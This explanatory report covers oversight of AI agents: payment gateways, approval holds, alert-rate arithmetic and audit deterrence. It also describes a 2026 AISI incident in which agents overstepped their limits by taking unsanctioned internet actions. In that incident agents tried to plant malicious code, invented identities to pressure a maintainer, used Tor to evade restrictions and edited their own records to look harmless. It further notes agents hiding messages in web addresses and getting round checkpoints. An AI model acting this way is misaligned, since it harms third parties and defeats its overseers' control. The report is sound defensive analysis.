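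Agents have many possible routes to an action. Surapani and colleagues cite a study that found 177,436 agent tools in public repositories, created between November 2024 and February 2026. An attacker might also disable the checkpoint. Povey's prototype traced each program from a separate process. If someone killed that process and the program kept running, the program would escape control, so Povey configured the system to kill the program too.

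The gateway can neither block nor log a payment that bypasses it, so the company still has to compare the gateway's log with the bank statement. Even a company that enforces its rules therefore needs some records from outside the enforcement system.

To close this route, the company should replace the old bank key and store the new one only in the gateway. It can also ask the bank to set its own limit on the account, which would still apply to payments that bypass the gateway.

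An agent can also get round the checkpoint by persuading the person who grants exceptions. In an interactive version of Jing's system, the agent could ask for wider access and a person would decide. Jing did not test this version and notes that people can be persuaded. Replacing the person with another agent may be worse, because agents can approve their own requests by routing them through one another, according to an industry analysis Jing quotes. If the invoice company let a second agent approve payments above €5,000, the same planted email might mislead both agents.

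## Choosing between blocking an action and reviewing it afterwards

A company with both a gateway and a reliable log still has to decide which to rely on for each action its agent can take. The gateway can block an action, hold it for a person's approval, let it through and alert someone at once, or let it through for later review. Most agents need a mixture of these because some actions, such as paying a stranger, are much riskier than others, such as choosing a cost code for an invoice.

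### Four questions about an action

1. *Can someone undo it?* The harm that matters is what remains after the reversal.
2. *How much harm can occur before someone responds?* This depends on how fast the agent can repeat the action.
3. *Can a rule pick out the harmful cases in advance?* "Payee not on the supplier list" is easy to check by machine, but "unreasonable price" is not.
4. *What does a wrong refusal cost?* It may cost a clerk five minutes, or it may stop a hospital's delivery of medicines.

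If the harm would be permanent, or would grow faster than anyone could respond, the company should stop the action before it happens. It can block the action if a rule identifies the harmful cases well, or hold it for approval if identifying them takes a person's judgement. If staff can step in before much harm occurs, an alert is enough. Actions that are easy to undo can wait for a later review.

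The cost of a wrong refusal can change the answer. Let *p* be the probability that an action flagged by the rule is harmful, *H* the harm that would remain after any repair, and *C* the cost of refusing a legitimate action. Refusing is the cheaper choice if *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which means

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*).

Suppose a wrong refusal of the €7,400 payment would cost €100 in staff time and late fees, and the company could not recover the money from a fraudster. The threshold is 100 / 7,500, or about 1.3%, so stopping the payment makes sense even if 98 in 100 such payments are honest. If a wrong cost code takes €5 of work to correct and a wrong refusal costs €20, the threshold is 80%. The formula is less useful for harm that is hard to price, such as a leak of an employee's medical details.

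| Action by the invoice agent | Can someone undo it? | Can a rule pick out the harmful cases? | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paying an account that is not on the supplier list | Often not | Yes | Block |
| Using a bank key outside the gateway | Not the payments made with it | Yes | Block |
| Paying more than €5,000 | Often not | Only the amount | Hold for approval |
| Changing a supplier's bank details | Yes, but not payments made meanwhile | No | Hold for approval |
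| Making more small payments than usual | Partly | Only roughly | Alert |
| Choosing a cost code | Yes | No | Review later |

An opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine similarly recommends a higher standard of evidence for agents that move money, modify records or send external messages than for one that summarises public documents. But the invoice agent does both kinds of work, so it makes more sense to rate its actions separately than to give the whole agent one rating.

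A blocking rule, like a withdrawn permission, has no effect if the service that carries out the action doesn't check it. Fortune (2026) describes a user who tells a shopping agent to search but not buy. The retailer receives a valid access token and completes the purchase, because only the agent's provider has the instruction not to buy. The article proposes limits tied to the task and a check before each action.

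Holding actions for approval works only if the approver can examine them. Data & Society (2026) stresses that people who oversee agents need the time, authority and resources to act on what they find. If Keller spends three minutes on each request, ten requests take half an hour of her day. Two hundred would take ten hours, and she would probably start approving them without reading them.

### How much can happen in 30 minutes

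Suppose an online marketplace uses an agent to pay its sellers. It makes 40 payments a minute, averaging €200. Someone corrupts the list of account numbers, and staff need 30 minutes to stop the agent. By then it has completed

40 × 30 = 1,200 payments, worth 1,200 × €200 = €240,000.

None of these payments comes near a €5,000 approval limit. The invoice agent makes about 41 payments a month, so it would probably make none in the same half-hour. A response time that is adequate for the invoice agent can be far too slow for an agent that makes payments more often.

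To keep the loss below €20,000, the marketplace would have to stop its agent within two and a half minutes, which leaves a person little time to read the alert. If the agent normally makes only four payments a minute, an automatic rate limit could stop it in time. If 40 a minute is normal, that limit would not help, but the marketplace could hold every payment in a queue for an hour before sending it to the bank. A response within 30 minutes would then stop all 1,200 payments, but every seller would be paid an hour later.

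The agent must not be able to release payments from that queue. Staff also have to remember the queue when they stop the agent, because payments already in it can still go out. Infosecurity Magazine recommends a tested procedure that halts the agent, revokes its credentials and cancels queued actions.

### Three days of unsanctioned actions, one hour of response

The company should count response time from the first harmful action. Counting from the alert leaves out the time before anyone noticed, which can be the longest part. This happened in July 2026 at the UK's AI Security Institute.

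AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs that tested the hacking abilities of seven models on two simulated networks. AISI gave the agents open internet access so that they could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several identities to press a maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

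Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. These figures are poor estimates of how often either model would act this way elsewhere, because most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and later agents found and used accounts and files it had left behind.

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring detected data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and soon found the malicious code. Within an hour of the alert, they ended all the runs and isolated the machines. But the unsanctioned behaviour had begun on 25 July, more than two days before the alert.

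Infosecurity Magazine cites the one-hour containment as evidence of the value of visibility. That is fair as a description of the response, but AISI was not watching the evaluation live. AISI says its general monitoring found the traffic afterwards, and that a monitor built for the evaluation could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner. Detection also depended on the agent's use of Tor to get round restrictions on GitHub, the platform that hosted the project. If the agent had sent everything over an ordinary connection, it might not have set off the alert.

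Nobody can take back a deceptive message, so the first question favours blocking it. A network rule could have allowed only downloads from a list of approved sites. AISI had left access open to make the tests realistic, and it concedes that it did not revisit this decision quickly enough as models improved. It is now adding the finer network controls it already used in all its other evaluations, and live monitoring that can flag or block actions. Even a rule that allows only downloads can let an agent send text, because the agent can put the text in the address it requests. OpenAI found that its agents had encoded messages to one another in web addresses.

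After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI set a goal of notifying staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces in its monitoring system, which examines models' reasoning and actions. The most severe alerts page responders at any hour. If responders cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. If the notification and the assessment each took the full 30 minutes, the marketplace's agent could pay out €480,000 before the pause. However, OpenAI designed the procedure for research and internal coding rather than payments, and the 30-minute notification time is a goal rather than a measured result.

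The new rule that doubt is a reason to pause may matter more than the speed of notification, because on-call staff had an alert on 27 June and let the run continue. OpenAI is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody answers a page.

OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It made this estimate after studying the incident and gives no false-alarm rate. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI also tried "auto-review", in which a second model checks tool calls that need elevated permissions before they run. Auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. It can block a call or ask the user first, so it does not depend on someone responding to an alert in time.

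### A thousand false alerts a day

Suppose a large company's agents take a million actions a day, of which 10 are harmful. A detector catches 95% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the harmless ones. On an average day it produces

10 × 0.95 = 9.5 true alerts and 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000 false ones.

At three minutes each, the alerts take about 50 hours to review. Fewer than one in a hundred is real, even though the detector is right about 99.9% of all actions. Harmful actions are so rare that a tiny error rate on the harmless ones produces most of the alerts. With π for the share of actions that are harmful, *d* for the detection rate and *f* for the false-alarm rate, the share of alerts that are real is

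π*d* / (π*d* + (1 − π)*f*).

An alert would arrive every 86 seconds on average, so two reviewers on duty around the clock would slowly fall behind. If the company could review only a random 400 of the 1,010 daily alerts, it would reach about four of the nine or ten real ones. *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) shows the same difficulty in a model of regulators and firms. When people have little time to review what an AI system flags, the false-alarm rate matters as much as the detection rate, and partial investment in monitoring can produce congestion instead of deterrence.

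Raising the detection rate of the company's detector from 95% to 99% would catch one more harmful action every two or three days, while halving its false-alarm rate would save 25 hours of review every day.

A second signal can cut false alerts much further if the company alerts a reviewer only when both signals flag an action. Suppose the second signal catches 90% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, and its errors are independent of the first detector's. Alternatively, the company could watch only payments, permission changes and external messages. Suppose these make up 50,000 of the million actions and include eight of the 10 harmful ones.

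| Method | True alerts | False alerts | Review time | Harmful actions missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First detector, all actions | 9.5 | 1,000 | 50 hours | 0.5 |
| Both signals, all actions | 8.6 | 10 | 56 minutes | 1.4 |
| First detector, selected actions | 7.6 | 50 | 2.9 hours | 2.4 |
| Both signals, selected actions | 6.8 | 0.5 | 22 minutes | 3.2 |

Both methods miss more harmful actions, but the company can review every alert that remains. When the company monitors only selected actions, most misses come from the two harmful actions outside the selection, so it should select actions by the harm they could cause, not by how easy they are to monitor. Alerting when either signal fires would catch nearly all 10 harmful actions but produce about 11,000 false alerts a day.

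As in the search for unregistered data centres, the two signals should fail for different reasons. If the second signal flags 30% of the first one's false alerts instead of 1%, about 300 remain, and the review takes 15 hours. Network traffic or the bank's list of payees is therefore probably a better second signal than another model reading the same transcript. The company can keep the alerts that only one signal raised and later check a random sample of them to estimate how many real cases it is missing.

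### When the prospect of an audit deters

Reviewing actions afterwards can also deter harmful ones, if whoever chooses them expects to be caught and has something to lose. Companies that face tax audits meet both conditions. Choi and Kim report that audits deter firms' tax avoidance in the United States, but also reduce investment and employment.

Joshua Gans and Richard Holden's October 2026 working paper models the same question for AI agents. In the model, according to Market Business News' *AI agent audits depend on records the agent cannot erase*, a provider sets the agent's objective and decides when to inspect its actions. The agent can stay within its authority or take an unauthorised action, and it can put effort into making that action harder to detect. More frequent audits deter some violations, but they also give agents that still break the rules a stronger reason to hide it.

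Both effects appear in a simpler example with invented numbers. Suppose an agent has 100 chances to break a rule, with gains spread evenly between 0 and 20 points in its objective. It loses 100 points if an audit finds a violation. It can spend 6 points of effort to hide the evidence, so that an audit finds it only one time in five. The agent breaks the rule whenever the gain exceeds the smaller of its two expected losses, with or without hiding the evidence.

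| | 5% of actions audited | 20% audited | 20% audited, with a log the agent cannot change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost of an open violation | 5 | 20 | 20 |
| Expected cost of a hidden violation | 7 | 10 | Hiding is impossible |
| Violations in 100 chances | 75, all open | 50, all hidden | 0 |
| Violations found, on average | 3.75 | 2 | 0 |

When the company raises the audit rate from 5% to 20%, the number of violations found falls by almost half, but the real number falls by only a third, so the company would overestimate its success if it counted only the violations found. *Cover-Ups* (Bloch and Kranton, 2024) models executives who hide misconduct in their organisations. In the model, successful cover-ups increase the incentive for further ones, and some changes reduce cover-ups in the short term but increase them later. A drop in violations in the first quarter after audits begin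 is therefore weak evidence that the audits work.

In the Gans and Holden model, infrequent random audits can deter every type of agent under three conditions. Evidence must survive attempts to hide it, the agent must not learn before acting whether it will be audited, and the provider must be able to build a strong enough penalty into the agent's objective. A stronger penalty cannot make up for missing evidence, because an agent that can easily erase everything leaves nothing to penalise.

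A company can meet the first condition, at least in part, by keeping logs where the agent cannot change them. It can meet the second by recording every run the same way and waiting until runs have finished to choose which ones to audit. The third condition is harder to meet, and the model is not evidence that deployed agents weigh gains against penalties in this way. In the AISI tests, the agent that submitted the malicious code edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless when someone challenged it in public. This shows that an agent can try to conceal its actions, but not that more audits would make it do so more often.

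### Who bears the penalty

In the model, the agent bears the penalty as a loss in its objective. The invoice company, however, rents its AI model and cannot change what its training rewarded. The agent may not learn from an audit in April unless someone retrains it or changes its instructions. A provider could use the findings in training, but penalising only the violations that audits found might also train the AI model to hide violations better. Kolt (2026), a legal scholar, warns that incentives, monitoring and enforcement may not work on AI agents.

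A fine or a lost payment falls on the company. *Does Your AI Need a Boss?*, by Chandrasekhar, Gesser and fellow lawyers at Debevoise & Plimpton, argues that delegating work to AI does not reduce a company's legal obligations, according to a summary of the paper. It suggests that a company respond to an agent that exceeds its authority by restricting its permissions, retraining it, suspending it or retiring it. These measures can prevent a repetition even if the prospect of them does not deter the agent.

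Penalties can still deter the people who instruct the invoice agent. In *Whistleblowers can contain the unethical externalities of human-AI delegation*, Purcell, Köbis and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people were more likely to request profitable misconduct from AI agents than from human ones, and the AI agents were more likely to comply. An audit of the invoice agent should therefore cover the instructions Weber and his colleagues gave it as well as the payments it made.

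### Giving credit for a safe stop

Gans and Holden also consider an agent with an unsolvable task that earns credit only for completion. If the only penalty for cheating is losing that credit, the agent has nothing to lose by trying. Suppose completion is worth 10 points and an unauthorised shortcut has a 30% chance of earning them. The shortcut is then worth 3 points on average, while stopping honestly earns nothing. If the provider gives 4 points for stopping and reporting the problem, stopping becomes the better choice.

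The AISI tests partly support this idea. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task without exceeding its scope, and AISI thinks near-impossible tasks encourage rule-breaking. But in other runs the agent acted the same way even though it had the instructions needed to solve the task as intended. So a reward for stopping would probably have prevented only part of the behaviour.

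The reward can also make an agent give up too easily. With 4 points for stopping, it would abandon any legitimate task it had less than a 40% chance of completing. The provider would need to check that the obstacle was real before giving the points. For the invoice agent, that check is simple. "Not paid, no approval from Keller" can count as a finished task if the approval system contains no approval for that invoice.
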